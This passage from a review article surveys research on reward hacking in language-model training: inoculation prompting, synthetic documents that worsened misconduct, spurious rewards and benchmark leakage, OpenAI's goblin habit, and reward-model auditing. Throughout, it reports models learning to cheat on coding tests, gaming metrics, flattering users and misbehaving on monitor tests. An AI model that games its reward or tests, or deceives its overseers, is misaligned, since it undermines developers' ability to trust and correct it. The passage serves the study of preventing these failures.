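The Institute's researchers also tried inoculation, and Jose and Stastny describe them as finding no measurable benefit. The researchers trained Olmo 7B six times, each time with a different ending to the system prompt, ranging from forbidding the cheating to asking for it. The model learned to cheat every time, soonest when the prompt asked for it. The highest rates of misconduct on the monitor and colleague tests came after training with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Jose and Stastny found.

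This is weak evidence that inoculation fails, because each prompt had only one run. In the Institute's document setting, two runs that differed only in their random seed had rates of 65% and 39% on the colleague test. Variation that large could easily hide a moderate benefit. The researchers also used a KL penalty of 0.02 and later found that removing it could produce more misconduct, so there may have been little misconduct to prevent. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence, but they come from one model and one environment.

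Anthropic's original result was also positive. According to Riché and colleagues, it reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75–90%.

Wong and colleagues found only partial protection, but they tested whether Qwen3-4B still cheated on code after they removed the prompt, not whether it showed wider misconduct. Some runs ended with little cheating, while in others the model had learned to cheat almost completely. The wording that protected best included an exact description of the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. To write such a description, a developer must already know the loophole precisely, and could therefore close it instead.

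*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a much better result on the same question. Two Qwen models cheated on nearly every arithmetic puzzle when the prompt contained a hint about the loophole, but almost never after the researchers removed the hint. Kohonen, a co-author of the work on adapters, argues that nobody should use inoculation to prevent reward hacking itself. Inoculation is meant to stop the model from generalizing more widely from flawed training, and doesn't make the training any less flawed.

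The kind of cheating may also matter. In *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?*, Jose (2026) reports that simple prompts that work in toy experiments don't scale to more realistic cheating. Cheating in the toy experiments is usually blatant, whereas in the more realistic examples the model makes a lazy attempt at a solution and adds code to pass particular tests. A prompt that makes a general statement about passing tests may not cover this.

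### Documents that made the misconduct worse

An inoculation prompt protects a model only during training that the developer controls. Jose and Stastny tested whether they could inoculate a model in advance, so that it would stay well behaved if someone later rewarded it for cheating. They generated about 56,000 synthetic documents (about 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

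When the researchers interviewed the model, the documents seemed at first to have inoculated it. It spoke favourably of reward hacking, and it kept to this view in debates and under prompts designed to change its answers. It also judged its own cheating more leniently than the original model did.

After reinforcement learning, however, the models trained on documents behaved worse than those that had learned to cheat without them. Their misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the probability of separating the scores this completely by chance is 1 in 126, or 0.008. The models trained on documents also did worse on all ten measures.

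The documents alone had increased misconduct on the monitor test, so part of the gap was there from the start, but the difference remained significant when the researchers excluded that test. The gap was also not simply due to more practice at cheating. These models learned to cheat sooner, after 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, but models in both conditions ended up cheating almost all the time, which left GRPO little to reinforce.

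Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link they were meant to break. This is plausible because text arguing that cheating is no sign of bad character still repeatedly mentions the two together. To test whether documents could steer later training at all, the researchers wrote another set describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents and then rewarded for cheating more often judged actions by their consequences when answering ethical questions. Learning to cheat without the documents had made no meaningful difference. The researchers conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

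One successful control isn't enough to establish that rule. The two sets of documents differed in topic and length as well as in whether the association was new. Two hundred million tokens is also very few compared with the hundreds of billions or trillions used in pretraining, and Jose and Stastny accept that a larger or more specific set of documents might work. For now, permission in the training prompt is the safer choice because it still reduced misconduct in the models trained on documents, although one wording became unreliable.

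### Newer forms of inoculation

Ordinary inoculation hides a behaviour more than it removes it. Typing the training prompt may bring the behaviour back, and Riché and colleagues found that prompts that only shared its keywords, or even had the opposite meaning, could too. Several variants from 2026 are designed to make the behaviour harder to trigger. Their developers tested them mostly with supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples.

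Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, inoculate only the examples that may contain bad behaviour. They repeat a small set of clean examples, paired with many different ordinary prompts, until these make up a quarter of the training, so the model sees good behaviour in a range of normal situations. In all six of their experiments, this stratified method reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts more than plain inoculation did, and on average it preserved more of the wanted behaviour. The model would still misbehave on request, though replacing half of the bad examples with clean ones roughly halved this.

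In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) use an invented word as the training prompt. The word is a new token that ordinary text can't produce, and the developers delete it before they release the model. They compared this with the stratified method on a Qwen model that had learned from examples of reward hacking:

| Training | Gaming the metric without the training prompt (0 to 100) | Misaligned answers when a user types the English training prompt |
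|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 78.4 | 30.4% |
| Stratified, with an English prompt | 16.9 | 14.7% |
| New word | 15.4 | 1.6% |

The original model gave misaligned answers to the English prompt 12.0% of the time, so the new word did better than leaving the model untrained. The behaviour is still in the weights, though, and returns if someone puts the token back.

Adapters share the advantage that users can't type them. In nine experiments, Riché and colleagues found that adapters were better on average than prompts at balancing the suppression of bad behaviour with the preservation of good behaviour, though the margins of error were too wide to say by how much. Adapters also worked on behaviours that no prompt could draw out of the model, such as answering in a cipher it had not yet learned. The adapter versions that preserved the most good behaviour also let through more bad behaviour.

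Inoculation prompting has worked less well against sycophancy. After training with the new word, Africa and Holmes's Qwen model agreed with users' wrong answers 27% of the time, compared with 30% without inoculation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* suggests that suppressing the tendency to agree is not enough, because the model has to reject the user's claim and work out the right answer.

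In reinforcement learning, unlike training on fixed examples, the model generates its own training data, so a prompt that permits cheating leads it to try more cheating and fewer honest solutions. This is probably why the Institute's model learned to cheat soonest when prompted to do so. Despite this drawback, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Africa and Holmes.

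Instead of giving the model permission to cheat, Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty that keeps it close to its default persona while it learns the task. In their reinforcement learning experiments, this cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models, by contrast, kept cheating in training and behaved better only elsewhere.

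## Random and wrong rewards that improve test scores

In the cases so far, training on a plausible reward made a model worse in some way. The opposite can happen too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO, but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with much poorer ones. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Every reward raised its score:

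| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reward often reinforced mostly sound reasoning.

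That explanation doesn't apply to rewards assigned by coin toss. The probability of a reward also made little difference, since the model improved even when each response had only a 0.1% chance of one. With 16 responses per problem, about 98% of the groups contained no reward at that rate and produced no update.

The gains did not carry over well to other models or newer tests. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. On AIME 2024, a harder contest, both rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the poorer rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

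### A habit that helped one model

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Writing code would not help every model. One version of OLMo 2 wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without it. The Llama models did not write any code in their answers.

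Code probably explains only part of the gain. If the model had used code on every problem and still been right 60.9% of the time, its accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points. Forcing the model to begin each answer by saying it would use Python raised accuracy by 15.0 points, still less than the random reward did. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers that contained code, the reward for boxed answers no longer helped, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500.

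### How clipping could turn noise into a drift

A random reward gives every response an average advantage of zero. When coin tosses decide the rewards for a good model, most of the answers they reward are right, but so are most of the answers they penalise, and the two effects cancel. Any consistent drift must therefore come from another part of the algorithm.

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping. GRPO often makes several updates on the same batch of responses, and clipping limits how far they go. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual limit of 0.2, a positive advantage stops having an effect once this ratio passes 1.2, and a negative one stops once it drops below 0.8. Suppose a coin toss sets the advantage to +1 or −1:

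| Ratio of current to earlier probability | Push if the advantage is +1 | Push if it is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | none | up |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | up | down | none |
| Above 1.2 | none | down | down |

On average, clipping pulls a token's probability back towards its earlier value. It starts pushing down a token that began at 0.02 once the probability passes 0.024, but a token that began at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping can only push that token up. Over many updates, this could concentrate probability on whatever the model already tends to write.

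The common token should rarely get the upward push, though. Its probability must first fall from 0.85 to 0.68, which takes a change in the token's score about five times as large as the change that raises the rare token's probability from 0.02 to 0.024.

Experiments disagree on whether accuracy improves without clipping. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain, though individual runs sometimes did well. Two of the three ways also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could itself explain the lack of progress. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same model and similar settings, but found that accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

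Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Clipping could still explain the improvement in test scores, because random changes tend to cancel over hundreds of updates while a small bias adds up. The improvement in runs without clipping is stronger evidence against that explanation.

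Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did improve on MATH-500, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of training without clipping, before its training broke down. But in their formula, the average damage exactly cancels the benefit that correct rewards would have brought, so random rewards give no average push towards right answers, however strong the model is. The theory can explain why a strong model doesn't get worse, but not why it improves.

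### Test problems in the training data

Qwen's pretraining data may have included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 had leaked into Qwen's pretraining data, and it fits the small gains on AIME 2025.

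Wu and colleagues also trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions that it could not have seen, because leakage alone doesn't prove that random rewards work by bringing back memorised answers. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. An inverted reward, which was higher for worse answers, quickly ruined performance, as one would expect from the flipped sign in GPT-2.

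The leakage explanation still relies on clipping, which Wu and colleagues use to explain how the memorised answers come back. The tokens of a memorised answer typically have high probabilities, like the token at 0.85. In the longer arithmetic problems, a typical token started at about 0.5. Clipping then keeps it between 0.4 and 0.6 without favouring either direction. The two groups mainly disagree about whether the drift amplifies memorised answers or a useful way of working.

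*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers little help in deciding between them. It identifies layers of the network that it says switch the model from reasoning to memorisation. But in the tests behind this claim, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes that the improvement came from memory.

Part of the gain may reflect understated starting scores rather than improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which the pretrained Qwen models had not learned to use, sharply lowered their scores. Without it, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well before reinforcement learning as after it. Training may therefore have largely taught the model to cope with an unsuitable format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also found discrepancies between the starting scores reported in papers including *Spurious Rewards* and official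 or standardised results.

### Gains on newly generated problems

Leakage can't explain everything, because random rewards sometimes help on new problems too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two published copies of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when the model had read another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Both copies trained on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. The test consisted of synthetic arithmetic problems.

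| Copy that wrote the responses | Copy in training | Accuracy before | Average gain | Accuracy in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from the same responses and rewards, so the difference can't come from how many right answers the coin tosses happened to reward. Mao and colleagues conclude that the later copy had abilities it wasn't yet using, and that even random updates could bring them out.

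The prompt also affects accuracy. Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without that instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

The best runs make the effect look more dependable than it is. The rewards contain no information about the right answers, but choosing the run with the highest test score introduces some. In the second row of the table, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for more than nine-tenths of the average gain over all 16 runs. The other 15 hardly improved on average. This looks more like a random walk that occasionally leads to a good habit than a steady drift.

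Each of the three explanations makes a prediction that conflicts with at least one result:

| Explanation | When random rewards should help | Conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | When clipping is on and the model's usual habits are good | Unclipped runs improved (Chen and colleagues) |
| Leakage | When the model has seen the test problems | Scores rose on synthetic problems (Mao and colleagues) |
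| Strength | When the model already gets most answers right | A model that started at 13.5% reached 80.0% (Mao and colleagues) |

More than one of these explanations could be correct, and the experiments differ in their models, prompts and settings. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the question open. They found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so any peculiarity of Qwen affects most of the evidence.

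### Narrow and broad prompts

Clay and colleagues tested whether the range of training prompts matters. They gave each response a random reward between 0 and 1. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100 mathematics problems, its scores rose, as in *Spurious Rewards*. When they trained it on 10,000 varied chat prompts instead, the model improved very little on MATH and got worse on the AMC contest problems.

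OLMo 3 did not benefit from either kind of training. When the supervised fine-tuned version was trained with random rewards on 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction following, its scores held up until about step 400. Its scores for school mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following then collapsed together, as its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, jumped.

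With only 100 mathematics prompts, entropy fell slightly and the damage was mostly confined to mathematics:

| Test | Before | After about 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 32% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65% | 62% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79% | 77% |

Random rewards helped Qwen and badly hurt OLMo 3 when each was trained on a narrow range of prompts, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the effect of random rewards depends entirely on the range of prompts. Clay and colleagues say elsewhere that the starting model matters too, because narrow training makes a model more certain of the answers it already favours, which helps only if those answers are good. The narrow set was also a hundred times smaller, so the model saw each prompt far more often. The researchers believe this repetition causes the effect, but they didn't test it separately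 from the range of topics.

### Random rewards as a control

A rise in test scores after training doesn't show that the reward was right. A developer who accidentally trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers would have seen a gain of 24 points and would have had little reason to check the labels. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends training with spurious rewards as a diagnostic control.

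A fair control run needs the same starting model, prompts, number of steps and clipping as the run with real rewards. A simple way to create one is to shuffle the real rewards among the responses to each problem, which keeps the number of rewards the same but breaks their connection with the answers. In the original experiment, coin-toss rewards raised the score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so knowing the right answers added only 7.7. Both kinds of run need several repetitions because a single lucky run can mislead, as the one that reached 80.0% did.

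Outperforming a random reward doesn't prove that a reward is good either. On MATH-500, training with the wrong-answer reward led to a score 2.7 points higher than training with the random reward, so this comparison would not have exposed the wrong-answer reward as a bad one. Gupta and Joshi recommend also training with a reward for format alone, trying more than one model family, and using test problems that are newer than the model. Training with the format reward shows how much of the gain comes from putting answers where the checker can find them.

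A random-reward run can also be much worse than no training. On OLMo 3, the narrow random run scored 54 points below the untrained model on GSM8K, so a useless reward that left mathematics scores unchanged would have beaten it by 54 points. Developers therefore also need to compare both runs with the untrained model, tested in a prompt format it can handle.

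## How OpenAI traced the goblin habit to a reward

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in more and more of their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional personality in ChatGPT. The reward also changed how the model wrote for people who had never chosen that personality. This was a side effect rather than a reversal, because OpenAI wanted the personality to be playful and nothing in its account suggests that training made it less so.

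### From a verbal tic to one reward

The first sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, and the increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time. As with GPT-4o, people sensed something odd that the standard tests missed.

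Creature words increased more sharply with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. ChatGPT users could pick a personality, which added instructions to the system prompt. For the "Nerdy" personality, the instructions were to be an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with Nerdy as without it.

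Although a prompt like that could produce goblins on its own, the habit was growing from model to model, so OpenAI suspected the training that taught models to follow personality instructions. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

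Comparing outputs for the same task was important because fantasy stories might both mention goblins more often and score higher than answers about tax. A simple average across tasks would then make goblins look rewarded even if they weren't. Even a slight preference for goblins could have mattered, because some algorithms, such as GRPO, can magnify small differences in score between responses to the same prompt. OpenAI doesn't say which algorithm it used.

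The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but OpenAI had applied it only in those conversations. To find out why goblins appeared elsewhere, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The absolute increases could still have differed greatly. If mentions tripled in both cases, for example, they might have gone from 3% to 9% of responses with the prompt and from 0.04% to 0.12% without it.

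### How the habit outlived the personality

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's outputs from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Some of the playful outputs that earned high rewards contained creature words, so a model trained on them would become more likely to use those words. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised data, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

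A KL penalty offers little protection against such a loop, because the reference model may already have the habit. Suppose 0.1% of responses mention a goblin, and the reward multiplies the weight of those responses by 7.4, as in the earlier example with β at 0.5. Training raises their share to 0.7%. If the next model starts by imitating these outputs and gets the same reward, its share reaches 5%, and repeating the process once more raises it to 29%. The penalty works normally in each round, but it measures only the change from that round's starting model. Real models would change more slowly, since only part of their supervised data comes from earlier outputs.

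OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. The drop came from removing the personality's prompt, since the reward had already shaped the model. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause of the habit.

Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI put on GitHub a few days before explaining the reason.

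OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. It says these changes make goblins less likely to turn up where they don't belong, but gives no measurements from a model trained after them. Even if goblins became rarer, it would be unclear how much each change helped, because OpenAI made both at once.

### From correlation to cause

OpenAI's explanation is probably right, because several kinds of evidence point to the same reward. But each finding is a correlation that could have another explanation:

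| Finding | Another possible explanation | Test that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Goblins cluster in the Nerdy personality | The prompt itself invites them | Give the prompt to a copy of the model from before the reward training |
| The Nerdy reward scores creature outputs higher | Those outputs are more playful throughout | Replace only the creature words and score the outputs again |
| Mentions rise with and without the prompt | Another reward or dataset affects both conditions | Repeat the training without the Nerdy reward |
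| The supervised data contains creature words | GPT-5.5 picked up the habit at another stage | Retrain without those examples |

Developers can investigate other habits in the same order. They first find where the behaviour clusters, then compare matched outputs under each reward, then track the behaviour across checkpoints with and without the suspected trigger. These steps take fairly little compute because they mostly use logs and saved models, and they can narrow a long list of possible causes to one or two. Developers then retrain without the main suspected cause and keep everything else the same. If that cause is a set of examples, they also need a run that removes the same number of examples at random, for the same reason that a new reward needs a random-reward control.

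### Goblins in controlled training

Zhao and colleagues tested how a goblin habit spreads by fine-tuning small open models on answers that always mentioned a goblin. They did this under a persona prompt, with no system prompt, or first one and then the other. These are the shares of answers that mentioned goblins afterwards:

| Training | Under the persona prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
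| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the persona prompt alone raised goblin mentions under other prompts only from almost nothing to 0.4%. This may still be consistent with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI reports only the relative increase, and such a rise could be large in relative terms. When the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, persona training raised mentions under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits the feedback loop, since the effect of rewarding one personality may spread further once creature words are in the general training data. The support is indirect, however, because the models learned from examples, not rewards.

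Zhao and colleagues also largely confined the habit to the training prompt. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 50.5% of its answers under other prompts. A KL penalty like the one they used against cheating reduced this to 6.1% and left the habit as strong as before under the training prompt.

### Auditing a reward model before training

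OpenAI identified the reward only after it had affected released models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) try to find biases in reward models before training. A language model reads answers and their scores, then proposes features that might raise the score. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove one feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model prefers answers with it but a judge model prefers answers without it.

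They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, and confirmed 10 of 17 candidate biases on new prompts. In a follow-up test with questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the score by 2.5 points on average. Under the standard assumption about how scores relate to preferences, people should prefer the invented details more than 90% of the time, but the judge preferred them 16% of the time.

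The reward model also often favoured answers with extra spaces between words. A policy might never learn to add them, because it would rarely write such an answer for training to reward. An audit can therefore find flaws that have no effect in practice. It can also misidentify a flaw, since a rewrite may change more than the intended feature. Wang and colleagues used three different rewriting models to reduce this risk. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a further safeguard, in which a suspected bias is kept only if it passes a rewriting test in both directions and the reward model also disagreed with a human's choice.

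Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe another OpenAI approach in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. They trained a model to write grading rubrics and rewarded it when a judge following the rubric reproduced a reward model's preferences. One reward model had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users. The rubrics written for it favoured accepting the user's premise, and one of the best rubrics placed a high value on concrete output even when it contained minor inaccuracies.

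The judge agreed with that reward model about 76% of the time. This is enough to reveal a general preference for agreement, but a rubric could leave out a rare word like "goblin" and lose almost no accuracy. Sodhi and colleagues also have not yet tested whether editing a rubric and training on it would remove the unwanted behaviour.

Finding a bias doesn't guarantee that a fix will work. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that standard benchmarks for reward models can't reliably predict whether removing a bias will help. The same fix can improve one policy and harm another, depending on what the starting model tends to write, even when the benchmark results are identical. So after removing a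 reward for goblins, a developer would still have to train a model and check whether it had picked up some other tic.

### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

The search through GPT-5.5's supervised data was a simple form of training data attribution, which looks for the examples responsible for a behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes methods that look for near-copies of a model's output from those that use gradients to estimate each example's influence. A word search can find mentions of goblins, but it wouldn't find the examples that taught a model to flatter users if each one used different words.

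In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for such examples before training starts. They run preference pairs through a model and record which internal features are more active for preferred responses than for rejected ones. They use those features to predict what DPO will strengthen. Goodfire's summary of the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, reports that the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what the model learned (R² = 0.9).

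To test the method on a known cause, the researchers added goblins to 5% of the supervised examples and 5% of the preference pairs. Llama-3.1-8B then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, often when they were irrelevant. The researchers tried filtering out the relevant tokens, subtracting a goblin score from the reward, inoculation prompting, and adjusting the model's internal activations during training. All four greatly reduced the habit, though filtering was less reliable for broader traits such as cheerfulness.

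The researchers had mixed success with problems that nobody had planted. DPO on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs, made models more willing to answer harmful requests. They traced this to pairs in which the preferred response complied with a request framed as fiction and the rejected one refused. Correcting for those pairs kept the gains in general performance without the loss of safety. But the fixes only partly reduced made-up web links, and they could not fully remove a new habit of praising users who asked nonsensical physics questions.

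Researchers can run these experiments only when a developer publishes its training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool to search for odd behaviours and another to trace them to training data. The search tool also works on closed models. Using it, they found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5+8=13, answered no and then gave 13 as the correct answer. They could trace causes only in Tülu 3, whose training data is public. Removing or balancing the suspect examples in that data reduced the unwanted behaviours.

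Filtering can also fail. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as using bold text and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible and retrained the model. For most habits, with refusal the main exception, this worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the filtered models used such phrases as often as before.

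The tools themselves worked. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that a judge model rated worst reduced this to zero, while removing 6,000 at random left it at 13.9%. In *Concept Influence* (2026), removing the most influential examples made misconduct less common, and training on those examples alone made it more common than training on the full dataset did.

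Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had already learned most of the seven habits before supervised fine-tuning, as part of a general assistant character. If so, almost any examples of an assistant at work would bring them out, and training on coding problems alone did produce most of them. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. OpenAI's filter for creature words could fail in the same way if a new model starts from a checkpoint that already has the goblin habit.

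## General methods for preventing reversed results

Filtering out goblins, correctness-gated rewards, the agreement penalty and inoculation prompting each deal with one kind of failure. Developers also need protection against faults they don't yet know about. In *Over Optimization*, Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward comes from a learned model, so the general methods aim mostly to limit the damage.

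### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far training can follow a bad reward, but doesn't change which responses the reward favours. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, point out that under the ideal policy, two responses with the same reward keep their relative odds whatever β is. Suppose a faulty checker gives a reward of 1 to both the right answer and one particular wrong answer, and 0 to everything else:

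| β | Right answer | Accepted wrong answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 25% | under 0.01% |

In every row, a quarter of the accepted answers are wrong. A stronger penalty limits the wrong answer only by limiting the right one too. The penalty also keeps bad output fluent, as it did when GPT-2 produced explicit text.

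Even a tiny KL divergence from the reference model doesn't guarantee that training has helped. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme mistakes are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless response once in a trillion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000,000. A policy that writes this response once in 100,000 attempts, but otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises the average reward by 10 at a KL divergence of only about 0.00015.

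Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies always exist when the rewards are heavy-tailed. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty does improve quality. They tested two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B, would overrate, the highest score they found was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That text was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and add only 0.02 to the average reward. This is mildly reassuring, but real errors probably do depend on quality, so the result for light-tailed errors may not apply. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for passing a test, rules out this particular failure.

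Experiments give conflicting results on how much a stronger penalty helps. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge model with 14 billion parameters. They did one run without a penalty and four with penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. All five runs showed similar reward hacking when evaluated by a stronger judge model. Perhaps even the largest weight was too small to restrain the policy on that task.

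Early stopping has the same limitation as the penalty, and developers can't tell from the proxy reward when to stop, but good timing can matter a great deal. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model, to summarise Reddit posts. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A larger "gold" reward model compared the summaries with human-written ones. Pythia's win rate rose from 15.7% before reinforcement learning to a peak of about 56%, then fell to 21.0% by the end of training.

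KL penalties also slow training. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalise large gradients instead. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a slight change to a response changes its score a lot. They argue that such sensitivity is often a sign of error. In their experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and judge models, the gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty. Their theory doesn't cover broad regions where the reward is consistently too high, so the method might not prevent flattery if the reward generally favours it.

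### Ensembles of reward models

Combining several reward models helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose one of five models wrongly gives an off-topic answer a score of 2.0, while the others give it −0.4, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.6. The mean is 0, the median is −0.5, and the mean minus the standard deviation is −1.0. If all five models give it 2.0, all three combined scores are also 2.0.

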